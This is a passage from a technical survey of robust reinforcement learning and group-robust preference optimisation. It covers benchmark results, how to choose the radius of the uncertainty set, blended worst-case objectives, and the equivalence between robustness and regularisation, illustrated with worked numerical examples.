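Re-Mix did less well in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data* (2026), which compares it with fixed ratios for mixing original demonstrations with relabelled excerpts from them. Re-Mix had no consistent advantage. In one test of following new instructions, it reached 73%, while a fixed ratio of 1:2 reached 89%. With only two sources to weigh, it is easy to try a few ratios by hand.

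### Preferences of several groups

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The model is the policy, and a common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has the loss

−log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here h is the increase in the log-probability of the preferred response since the start of this training, minus the increase for the rejected one, and β is a constant. The loss is 0.69 at the start and 0.13 when βh reaches 2. If most people in the data prefer one kind of response, the average loss can be low even when the loss for everyone else is high.

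In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to this loss and add the group's name to the prompt. They trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. With a variant of DPO, robust training achieved a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training for the country with the worst results, and it narrowed the gap between countries. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the objective can lower average performance and helps little when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

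Because the prompt names the group, the model can answer each group differently, so helping one need not hurt another. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), a single averaged reward matched the majority's choices 56.2% of the time and those of two minorities about 41% and 40% of the time. Learning a separate reward for each kind of preference raised these figures to 63.5%, 68.8% and 73.1%, without a worst-case objective.

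Learning a separate reward for each group requires enough data from each one. The 2024 method MaxMin-RLHF learns these rewards and maximises the lowest. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) questions whether this protects the worst-off group when that group also has little data, since its reward may then be badly estimated. *APPA* (2026) keeps some weight on every group, arguing that training only on the worst group's reward discards useful information from the other groups' rewards and may stall.

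The noise problem also arises here. If one group's loss can't fall below 0.6, minimising the largest loss doesn't require reducing another group's loss from 0.5 to the 0.2 it could reach. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, therefore compare each group's result with the best that a single fixed mix of responses could do for that group. They tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix was worth 1.08 times as much as the method's choices, 1.12 times as much as random choices, and 1.28 times as much as the choices of a policy trained on the whole population's preferences. Random choice therefore did better than the trained policy by this measure. The new method did better than both in every group, including the population as a whole.

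Group DRO can also help when the groups are types of problem instead of types of people. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, group mathematics problems by how often the model currently solves them and give more weight to groups with high loss. In a small study, first-attempt accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 39.6%. Average performance also rose in the main tests, where the share of problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts went from 62.0% to 67.6%. The training method scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, so a problem on which all attempts fail gives almost no signal, which should keep the weight from concentrating on problems the model cannot yet solve.

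### Groups that nobody listed

The designer's choice of groups determines who gets protection. Suppose 95% of group A has a loss of 0.2 and the other 5% has a loss of 2.0, which gives A an average of 0.29. If group B has a loss of 0.4, group DRO shifts weight from A to B, so that 5% counts for even less than before, despite having the highest loss.

Splitting A would reveal them, but only if the designer knows where to split. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, most with little data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues avoids this problem by letting groups overlap, and the data it needs grow only with the logarithm of the number of groups. The error bound is still larger for smaller groups, and for a group that makes up 1% of the population it is about ten times the bound for the whole population. The designer must also know which groups each user belongs to, both during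 training and when the policy is used.

Some errors occur before any weighting is applied. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training can't recover options that nobody was asked about, correct unrepresentative feedback or fix a mislabelled group.

Panaganti and colleagues group questions by how successfully the model answers them. This needs no labels, but it requires a reliable way to check each answer, which exists for mathematics but not for disputed opinions.

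CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples, needs neither group labels nor a list of groups. A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data can't have an average loss above CVaR, so lowering CVaR limits the loss of every such group, known or not. If groups A and B are equally large, the hidden 5% of A make up 2.5% of the data, so α = 0.025 would cover them. However, the worst 2.5% of examples may be mostly mistakes and noise, and the policy would then train mainly on those. Sagawa and colleagues chose listed groups for a related reason: broader sets can make a model prepare for distributions that are unlikely to occur.

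## How trained policies hold up in tests

Most tests of robustness follow the same procedure, whatever the training objective. The researcher freezes the policy, moves one property of the environment, such as the robot's mass, away from its nominal value in steps, and plots the average return at each value. Papers often reduce the resulting curve to its mean or its lowest point, and the policy with the highest mean may not be the one with the highest minimum.

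*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that reports both. It has six simulated robots with up to three uncertain parameters each, and it tests the frozen policy at every point on an evenly spaced grid of parameter values. The table shows average results from ten training runs on two of the robots. Ordinary training uses TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. M2TD3 trains against an adversary that sets the uncertain parameters, and NR-MDP trains against one that alters the robot's commands.

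| Method | Ant, mean | Ant, worst | HalfCheetah, mean | HalfCheetah, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2,600 | −124 | 2,351 | −546 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 | 20 | 6,170 | 2,211 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 2,323 | 4,001 | 2,032 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 960 | 207 | −212 |
| NR-MDP | 4,198 | −745 | 1,389 | −819 |

On the four-legged Ant, domain randomisation has the best mean score, but its worst score is close to zero because the policy fails at some masses. On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation also has the highest worst score, though its lead over M2TD3 is well within the variation between training runs. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that worst-case training adds little on HalfCheetah because the runner stays balanced even when its mass or friction changes.

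### The tested range

Suppose a fast policy returns 100 at the nominal mass and loses 2 for each 1% change in mass. A careful policy returns 80 and loses 0.5 for each 1% change. If the tests cover changes of up to 10%, the fast policy has the higher mean (90 against 77.5) and the higher worst score (80 against 75). With changes of up to 20%, it still has the higher mean (80 against 75), but the careful policy has the higher worst score (70 against 60). With changes of up to 40%, the careful policy scores higher on both measures.

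Published ranges differ far more than this. In RRLS, one of Ant's legs can have up to 75 times its normal mass, whereas many tests in other benchmarks stop at changes of 40%. A range can also be too severe to show which methods are more robust. When *GEM* (2026) scaled a robot's mass in the maze task AntMaze, every method, including behaviour cloning, scored close to zero.

The benefit of robust training also depends on the type of shift. *DR-SAC* (2025) tests a distributionally robust version of soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm. When random actions replaced 20% of the commands in a pole-balancing task, the robust version's average return was 240, at least a third higher than any other method's. Its return was only about 6% higher than ordinary SAC's when the damping of a robot's back joint varied by up to 50%.

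Researchers who choose the range of test conditions after seeing the results could pick one that makes their method look better. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this for two parameters, torso mass and friction, by using the ranges Pinto and colleagues chose in 2017. Agrawal and colleagues likewise followed an earlier paper's protocol when they tested BE-DROIL. Another safeguard is to publish results across a range of disturbance strengths. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) shows returns at five strengths as well as at the one chosen for each robot's main comparison.

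### Shifts the policy trained on

A policy may do well in a test because it was trained on the same shifts. When Zouitine and colleagues tested NR-MDP's HalfCheetah policy, it returned 10,990 against the adversary it had trained with, but averaged 1,389 over the grid of masses and friction values, which its training hadn't included.

Gu and colleagues' Robust-Gymnasium tests policies both with disturbances that are present during training and use, and with disturbances that appear only after training. On HalfCheetah, noise in the observations or actions reduced the returns of standard algorithms in both cases, but the returns fell faster when the noise was new to the policy. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores policies by their average return under disturbances that training didn't include.

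Policies can struggle even when only the strength of a disturbance changes. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies trained against attacks of one fixed strength handled that strength well, but not much weaker or stronger attacks. Policies trained on randomly chosen strengths handled a wider range.

An early comparison, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), confirms that settings beyond the training range are harder for policies than settings inside it. Two standard algorithms also generalised better on their own than with EPOpt, which trains on the simulators where the policy does worst. EPOpt helped only when combined with one of the two algorithms and one of two network designs, on tasks with continuous actions.

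### Tuning for each environment

Learning rates, network sizes and uncertainty radii can matter as much as the choice of method. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, tuned ten offline and imitation methods separately on up to 114 datasets. On the 49 datasets where they could compare tuned results with runs of the original code at recommended settings, tuning reversed the order of two well-known methods, BCQ and IQL. Rankings also changed with the choice of datasets, even when each selection was about as large as an established benchmark. These tests didn't involve shifts, but they show that a new method can easily beat an old one because it was tuned better.

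When the environment may shift, the designer usually can't tune hyperparameters in the environment where the policy will run. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes measuring a method's sensitivity as its score when tuned separately for each environment minus its score with the best single setting for all of them. If a method scores 0.9 with separate tuning and 0.6 with one shared setting, its sensitivity is 0.3. A designer who has to choose the settings in advance should expect a score closer to 0.6.

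### RobustRLlib

RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium each tested four robust methods. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, has 17, along with six standard algorithms.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What changes | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS (2024) | 6 simulated robots | masses, friction, outside forces | worst and mean return over a grid |
| Robust-Gymnasium (2025) | over 60, including teams of robots | observations, rewards, actions, environment | return under the chosen disturbance |
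| RobustRLlib (2026) | 14, from walking to driving | the same, plus delays and more changes of appearance | mean normalised score over many settings |

The tests in RobustRLlib cover 273 settings: 220 for the main comparison, 44 for separate kinds of shift and 9 for tests that include combined shifts. In the standard tasks, Chen and colleagues trained each method five times from different random seeds, froze the policies and ran each one for 20 episodes per setting. To compare tasks with different rewards, they converted the average return R into a score,

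S = 100 × (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min),

where R_min and R_max are fixed reference returns for the task. For the one-legged Hopper, a random policy sets R_min at −20 and an expert sets R_max at 3,234, so a return of 1,607 scores 50.

The main comparison has four levels of severity. On the walking robots, these levels change gravity, body dimensions or mass, and motor strength by 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% in either direction. The robust methods had a higher average score than the standard ones at every level, but their lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the strongest. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew, and the robust methods' fell by about 5 points more, so their advantage came from scoring higher at the mildest level. On the walking robots, domain randomisation had also trained policies on changes of up to 10%, the same size as the mildest test shift.

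Part of the robust methods' lead comes from the standard algorithms they are built on. To separate out this effect, Chen and colleagues compared each robust method with its base algorithm when a matching one was available.

| Kind of robust method | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, modified learning objective or inputs | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, modified training environments | +6.6 | +9.6 |
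| Offline, modified learning objective | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, modified data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, futures generated by a learned model | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The online methods, which can collect new experience, gained more over their base algorithms than the offline ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the offline methods' fixed datasets may not cover the tested shifts, and that their cautious updates, used to avoid overestimating returns, may leave less room for improvement. The online gains may be somewhat inflated, because two of the five online methods compared, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps while their base algorithm trained for 2 million. For the methods that generate futures, most of the lead over the average standard algorithm came from a strong base algorithm, and the 95% interval for what the methods themselves added runs from −0.3 to 4.9.

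A method's intended purpose did not reliably predict where it did best. In tests of one shift at a time, domain randomisation with SAC did best among the online methods on changed physics, as intended, but also on delays, which it had not trained on. ATLA-SA, which trains against an adversary that distorts observations, did best on both observation and action shifts. Its 100-step memory may help it recognise any persistent disturbance. Most of these tests used only Hopper, so the ranking may differ on other robots.

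Combined shifts were much harder. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and offline robust methods, ATLA-SA and RORL, on Hopper with altered friction, masses and motors, occasional pushes, noisy commands and a delay of one or two control steps, all at once. They ran a similar test on Pusher, a robot arm that pushes an object to a goal. Both methods fell below half their nominal score. When each shift was applied alone, the physical changes lowered scores the most on both tasks. The second-largest drop came from delay on Hopper, at about two thirds of the score, and from moving the goal by 25 cm on Pusher, at a quarter. However, the physical changes on Pusher were extreme, with link masses multiplied by 0.03 to 32, so the order of these effects partly reflects the chosen ranges.

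Random variation can also distort comparisons between single and combined shifts. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) tests every policy on the same pairs of starting states and disturbances, fixed in advance, so that a policy can't look more robust because it started from easier positions.

### Safety limits and cameras

A policy can maintain its return when the environment shifts but still violate a limit that the return doesn't measure. In RobustRLlib, a simulated arm had to open a drawer by more than 30 cm under 14 physical changes or delays beyond those used in training. Domain randomisation with PPO, a standard algorithm, matched the 99.6% success rate of a method called SPiDR-PPO. But domain randomisation kept strain at the arm's joints within the limit in 0% of episodes, compared with 84% for SPiDR-PPO.

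*SPiDR* (2025) describes a method that trains with an explicit safety limit and adds a penalty where simulators with different physics disagree about the next state. Domain randomisation was not given this limit, so its result shows that its objective omitted something the user would care about, not that it failed at that objective. In tests on two real robots, SPiDR met its safety constraints without any prior training on those robots. On a simulated humanoid, the two policies with the highest scores under other shifts survived only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed actions.

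RobustRLlib's last test used a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot commands. The policy controlled two arms inserting a battery into a computer mouse. At the strongest changes tested, it kept 0.95 of its nominal performance under altered gravity but only 0.33 under image blur. Altered brightness changed the pixels about seven times as much as blur but barely lowered performance, so the amount of change in the image did not explain the drop. The test covered one model on one task, and the score measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration.

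Other tests rank the disturbances differently. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), seven such policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of undisturbed attempts and 40% to 63% of disturbed ones. On average, they kept 48% of their undisturbed success rate when actions were delayed, 70% when the physics of objects changed and 78% when a distracting object was present. Results without disturbances were a poor guide to how policies ranked with them. CogACT succeeded slightly less often than AVA-VLA without disturbances (94% against 95%) but more often with them (58% against 50%). *Knocked Off Course* (2026) describes another benchmark, RobustVLA, in which errors in executing actions did the most damage.

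An uncertainty set that covers only physics does not include blur or delay. A policy could have the best possible worst-case return over every plausible mass, gravity and friction value and still fail when the camera lens gets dirty. Handling delay requires adding recent actions to the state, and handling blur requires separate protection, such as training on altered images.

### Why the lowest tested score is too optimistic

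If we could measure the expected return in each tested environment exactly, the lowest of these returns would be an upper limit on the worst-case return over the whole uncertainty set. It would be higher than the worst case if the tests missed the worst environment. Sampled tests therefore can't provide a safety guarantee, which needs a lower limit on the worst-case return.

Random sampling can still put an upper limit on how common worse environments are. If a frozen policy fails in more than a fraction ε of environments, the probability that it passes N independent random tests is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The same bound appears in the proof of a more general result in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026). A policy that fails in more than 1% of environments could therefore pass 100 tests with a probability of up to 37%, and it takes 299 passes to bring this below 5%. Even then, up to 1%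 of environments could be disastrous. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) gives guarantees of this kind. They bound the probability of drawing a worse environment, but not how bad it could be. They also require test environments to come from the same distribution as those met in use.

A grid covers the range more evenly, but it can miss a failure between two grid points, and its size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten values per parameter, three parameters make 1,000 environments and ten parameters make 10 billion. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) uses a grid to score policies, but notes that searching for the worst environment this way won't scale to many parameters. The RRLS grid also keeps each parameter fixed throughout a run, so it can't measure the worst case over a rectangular set, where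 the adversary can choose different physics in every state.

Noise can make the estimate of worst-case performance too low. If we run only a few episodes in each of many environments, the lowest average will often come from an environment where the policy was unlucky. Repeating the test there with fresh episodes removes this bias, but it doesn't reveal environments that the first test missed.

Searching for failures gives a better estimate of a policy's robustness than sampling at random. When Gu and colleagues let a language model choose the errors in a simulated Ant's observations, the return fell more than it did with uniformly random errors from the same range. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), random testing needed 198 times as many samples to find failures as a learned failure predictor did in one case, and 3,100 times as many in another.

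Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for weaknesses in a four-legged robot's controller that had already performed well in a demanding underground competition. They trained an adversary to make the robot fall by applying a sequence of small disturbances, including errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation and changes in the commanded speed. They limited the disturbances to realistic sizes and penalised abrupt changes in them. The adversary still made the robot fall on flat ground, and tests on the real robot confirmed the weakness.

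Retraining a policy to fix one weakness may leave another. In a simpler simulation, Shi and colleagues limited an adversary to sideways pushes in one direction, then retrained the controller on the pushes that had made the robot fall. A new adversary that could push from both sides knocked the robot over again, mostly by pushing in the direction that the retraining had left out.

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) provides a proof by dividing the entire parameter range into cells and calculating an upper limit on the policy's loss that holds throughout each cell. The largest of these limits then holds for the whole range. If a limit is too loose, the cell can be split, but every cell must be included, even if its limit is hard to calculate. For a neural network that controls a robot in a detailed physics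 simulator, useful limits are usually too hard to calculate, so designers have to rely on searches and sampled tests.

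## What robustness costs in average performance

A robust policy has lower returns in likely environments in exchange for smaller losses in unlikely ones, and a larger uncertainty set can lower those returns further. Designers may still want a large set as a precaution, because tests seldom establish how bad the worst environment is.

With the Fast policy, the walking robot's return is 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one. With Careful it is 8 and 4, and with Crawl it is 5 on both. Suppose the designer estimates the chance of a wet floor at 0.1 and allows a total variation radius of r around that estimate. The chance can then rise to 0.1 + r, so the lowest average return is 9 − 10r for Fast, 7.6 − 4r for Careful and 5 for Crawl.

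| Radius | Gait chosen | Average if the estimate is right | Lowest average in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.23 | Fast | 9.0 | 9.0 falling to 6.7 |
| 0.23 to 0.65 | Careful | 7.6 | 6.7 falling to 5.0 |
| above 0.65 | Crawl | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the estimated probability is correct, a radius of 0.3 lowers the robot's average return by 1.4 per run, or 16%, and a radius of 0.7 lowers it by 44%. This loss can be much larger than the improvement in the worst case. At r = 0.25, Careful's lowest average return is 6.6 and Fast's is 6.5, so choosing Careful raises the worst-case average by 0.1 but lowers the average at the estimated probability by 1.4. Careful still scores higher on the robust objective because that objective depends only on the worst distribution in the set.

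### Measured trade-offs

Agrawal and colleagues measured the trade-off for RBFM-Heavy, which searches a pretrained model for a robust imitator. They ran it on a four-legged robot's jumping task with radii of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, then changed the stiffness of the ground contact. With small radii, the return was higher on the original ground but fell sharply as the stiffness changed. Larger radii lowered the return on the original ground modestly and made the decline more gradual. They judged 0.8 the best compromise.

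That choice again relied on tests in altered environments. RBFM-Heavy's divergence can't reach 0.8, so radii of 0.8 and 1.0 should in theory give the same policy. Any difference between the two policies must come from training.

The best radius depends on the size of the shift. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested radii from 1 to 50, on that method's scale, with the one-legged Hopper. A small radius was enough when the test noise was 0.05. When the noise was 0.2, a radius of 1 did worse, but radii of 20 or 50 restored performance. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes the opposite error, choosing too large a radius. Once the uncertainty set covers the dynamics the policy will meet, a larger radius protects against further shifts but lowers the return if those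 shifts never occur.

The loss in average performance varies widely between methods and robots. EPOpt had a 5% lower mean return than domain randomisation on Hopper, and M2TD3 had a 26% lower mean return on Ant, but both performed far better than domain randomisation in the hardest environments.

### When protection costs nothing

The trade-off disappears if one policy is best in every environment in the set. If better soles raised Fast's return on wet floors to 6, Fast would beat the other gaits on both floors and would be chosen at every radius.

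In an example from Goyal and Grand-Clement, robust training improved worst-case returns only slightly or not at all. They compared the ordinary optimal policy with robust ones at three sizes of uncertainty set. For their factor sets, the ordinary policy's worst-case returns were 94.40, 92.21 and 90.04, the same as the robust policy's, so no policy could have had a better worst case. For the larger s-rectangular sets, robust training raised the worst case slightly, from 85.46 to 86.62 at a radius of 0.09.

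Robust training also has little to gain when the uncertainty set is small. Yang and colleagues prove this for long-run average reward under total variation sets of radius r. Let H₀ be the nominal problem's bias span, which measures how much the starting state matters. Some policy that is optimal in the nominal environment has a worst-case average reward at most rH₀ below its nominal average. No policy's worst case can exceed the best nominal average, so robust training can improve on that policy's guarantee by at most rH₀. With H₀ = 20 and r = 0.001, the improvement is at most 0.02 per step.

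Robustness can even raise average performance when the nominal model is a rough estimate. Ordinary training exploits errors in the estimate, while a robust objective makes the policy rely less on the estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) trained controllers on different logged datasets and found that increasing the radius up to a tuned value consistently lowered their average running cost. With some datasets, the robust controller matched one with full information, but its results varied much more from test to test.

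Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) show in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* that, for concave rewards, a little robustness greatly reduces the variance of the reward on new data, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller. The mean changes so little because it is almost flat near the best decision. For example, if moving a distance x from that decision changes the mean from 10 to 10 − x² and the variance from 4 to 4 − 4x, a move of 0.1 lowers the mean by 0.01 and the variance by a tenth. A robot with only three gaits can't make such a small change, so switching gaits lowers its average by 1.4 at once.

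### Choosing the radius

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lists three ways to choose the radius of a Wasserstein set, and these also apply to other sets. The designer can make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, choose the radius by validation, or treat it as a design parameter that reflects how cautious the policy should be.

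Confidence regions are the most principled of these when the only problem is limited data. If 10 of the robot's last 100 runs met a wet floor, the usual 95% interval is about 0.1 ± 0.06, and with a radius of 0.06 the robust choice is still Fast. After 1,000 runs, the margin would be about 0.02. But if the robot then moves to a rainier city, we can't tell from the old runs how much larger the radius should be.

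Confidence regions are also often larger than necessary. A guarantee requires only that the calculated worst case doesn't exceed the true return, which can be true even if the set doesn't contain the true kernel. For the robot, overestimating the chance of a wet floor doesn't endanger the guarantee, so the designer can use a one-sided interval, which cuts the margin from 0.059 to 0.049. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses Bayesian inference to choose both the size and the position of the sets, and obtains better policies with the same guarantee.

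Radii taken from theoretical bounds can be even looser. When Luong and colleagues tested their formula on a range of simple reward distributions, the radius was at least 2.79 times the 95th percentile of the estimation error.

Gotoh's group warn against fixing a confidence level such as 90% regardless of the data and the objective, because this can make decisions very conservative. They use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data, to estimate the mean and variance of the reward at each radius. The designer then uses the curve of these estimates to pick a radius.

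*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests each candidate radius differently. It computes the robust decision and its worst-case guarantee, then checks how often that guarantee holds on batches of data. If no candidate's guarantee holds often enough, it doubles the largest radius until one does. Choosing the radius with the lowest validation loss instead could undo the protection, because rare bad cases have little effect on the average validation loss.

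Data from several environments can show how much environments differ. The Michigan voting study compared groups of cities this way to estimate a radius. The estimate is useful if the next environment differs from the known ones about as much as those differ from each other.

### Scoring both the average and the worst case

Even with a well-chosen set, the worst-case objective still ignores how a policy performs in the nominal environment. In 2006, Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed to maximise a blend of the two:

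c × nominal return + (1 − c) × worst-case return, with c between 0 and 1.

For the robot, suppose the blend puts weight c on average return at the estimated probabilities and 1 − c on the lower of the two floors' returns. Fast then scores 9c, Careful 4 + 3.6c and Crawl 5, so Fast is best when c is above 0.74, Careful when c is between 0.28 and 0.74, and Crawl when c is below 0.28. The blend is the same as a worst case over a contamination set of radius 1 − c, in which an adversary controls a share 1 − c of the runs and sends them all to the worst floor. Choosing c is therefore the same as choosing a radius, and the designer still has to do it.

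Xu and Mannor compute the best policy for every c so that the designer can look at the whole curve. When only the rewards are uncertain, the best score is a piecewise linear function of c, so an algorithm can move from one breakpoint to the next without trying every value. They applied this method to a machine whose running costs rise and become more uncertain as it ages, and which the operator can replace at a known price. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, while the most cautious policy had costs of 18.76 and 25.68. Choosing the cautious policy therefore raised the nominal cost by 12% and lowered the worst-case cost by 12%, and other policies fell between these extremes.

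Uncertain transitions make the blend much harder to optimise. Suppose a robot at a junction can choose a safe action worth 5 or a risky one worth 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case. Let c be one half, so that the nominal and worst-case terms count equally. If the robot took a route that always leads to the junction, the risky action is better, because 8 + 4 exceeds 5 + 5. If it took a route that leads there only under the worst-case kernel, its choice affects only the worst-case term, and the safe action is better because 5 exceeds 4. The best action therefore depends on how the robot got there, so the optimal policy needs memory, and finding it is intractable in general.

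A designer who doesn't want to commit to one set can also specify several. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use nested sets, each with its own confidence level. Suppose the chance of a wet floor is at most 0.2 with 90% confidence and at most 0.5 for certain. The worst-case average is then calculated with a chance of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23, at which Fast is still best. With a single set reaching up to 0.5, the designer would have chosen Careful.

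### Blending over possible rewards

An imitator may know the dynamics but not what the expert was trying to achieve. For this case, Brown, Niekum and Petrik, in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), propose a method called BROIL:

1. Use Bayesian inference to draw many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations.
2. Score each policy by its expected return under every one of them.
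3. Choose the policy with the highest value of c × mean + (1 − c) × CVaR, where CVaR is the average over the worst few per cent of the reward functions.

The dynamics are fixed, so the return under any reward is a weighted sum of the policy's occupancy measure. The third step is therefore a linear program and doesn't require a rectangular set. A laptop can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

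Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on another ageing machine, with 2,000 sampled cost functions. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for an old machine. At c = 1, the policy never replaced any parts. At c = 0, with CVaR over the worst 1%, it sometimes replaced them in middle age and always did so in the oldest state. Values of c between 0 and 1 greatly improved CVaR with only a small loss of expected return.

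BROIL can also score a policy by its return minus the expert's, which changes what counts as risky. In one grid, the demonstrator had walked only on white cells, so the penalty for entering red cells was uncertain. When BROIL maximised the CVaR of the return itself, its policy took a short cut through a red cell. When it maximised the CVaR of the difference from the expert, its policy avoided red cells, because a route through them would score far below the expert's if the penalty turned out to be large. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to continuous problems.

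### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation subtracts a penalty from the training objective, for example to stop a policy committing too strongly to one action. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that some robust objectives are equivalent to regularised objectives.

Suppose the dynamics are known, but the vector of rewards for the actions in a state may differ from its nominal value by a Euclidean distance of up to r. In the worst case, the rewards of the most likely actions fall most, and the expected reward falls by r times the Euclidean length of the policy's probability vector. With two actions, that length is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and about 0.71 for one that picks each with equal probability. Protecting against uncertain rewards therefore encourages a policy to spread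 its choices. The entropy bonus in algorithms such as soft actor-critic has a similar effect, and it corresponds to protecting against a set of possible rewards that depends on the policy.

If the transitions are uncertain instead, the penalty also depends on the values of the states. For a Euclidean ball of radius r around each next-state distribution, the robust update becomes

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − γr‖V‖,

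where E is the expectation under the nominal kernel and ‖V‖ is the length of the vector of all state values. The algorithm no longer has to search for the worst distribution for every state and action. It computes one length per sweep and otherwise runs ordinary value iteration.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a longer version of the work, reports that planning on a grid of 25 cells took 0.01 seconds without robustness, 0.03 seconds with the penalty and 119 seconds with a numerical search for the worst case. A faster search would narrow this gap a great deal, since Iyengar's robust planner for chi-square sets took only two to five times as long as ordinary planning. With neural networks on the pole-balancing task Cartpole, a learning step took 0.25 milliseconds for the ordinary method, 0.83 with the penalty and 7.7 with the search. Under altered physics, the two robust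 methods performed similarly to each other and usually better than the ordinary one.

The fast formula can be too conservative because the ball includes "distributions" whose probabilities don't sum to 1. If all 25 states are worth 10, no valid change in the transitions can do harm. But ‖V‖ is then 50, so at γ = 0.99 and r = 0.002 the formula still subtracts about 0.1 at every update. The theory also requires a small radius, here at most about 0.002, and the limit shrinks as the number of states grows. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) restricts the set to valid probability distributions, which makes the policies less conservative. For common sets, its updates take one to three times as long as ordinary ones.

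Many offline methods avoid actions that are missing from the log. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that these methods in effect solve robust MDPs with particular uncertainty sets. Avoiding these actions can therefore reduce average return in the same way as explicit robust training does, even if the designer did not ask for robustness or choose an uncertainty radius.

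### A floor on the worst case

Designers usually find a penalty's weight by trial and error. It may be easier to state the worst result they would accept. If the robot must average at least 3 on wet floors, it can use Careful in three quarters of its runs and Fast in the rest. Its overall average is then 7.95, compared with 7.6 for Careful alone.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train policies in this way against an adversary that distorts observations. One version of their method accepts a fall in return of at most a fraction η under attack. It alternates between two updates:

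1. Change the policy to raise its ordinary return minus λ times an estimated upper limit on the loss under attack.
2. Raise λ if that estimate exceeds the tolerance, and lower it otherwise.

The table compares SA, an existing method that keeps λ fixed, with RaC-SA, which adjusts λ. Both penalise policies whose actions change a lot when an observation changes slightly. The last column gives the lowest result against three families of trained attackers.

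| Robot | Method | Return without attack | Return under worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SA | 4,903 | 3,796 |
| HalfCheetah | RaC-SA | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | SA | 3,555 | 1,129 |
| Hopper | RaC-SA | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | SA | 6,129 | 401 |
| Walker2d | RaC-SA | 5,763 | 3,866 |

On Walker2d, the adjustable weight lowered the ordinary return by 6% and raised the return under attack almost tenfold. On HalfCheetah it improved both, while on Hopper it lowered the ordinary return by over a third and gave no protection. Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot, far more than earlier studies, but they reported the trained policy that did best under attack, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

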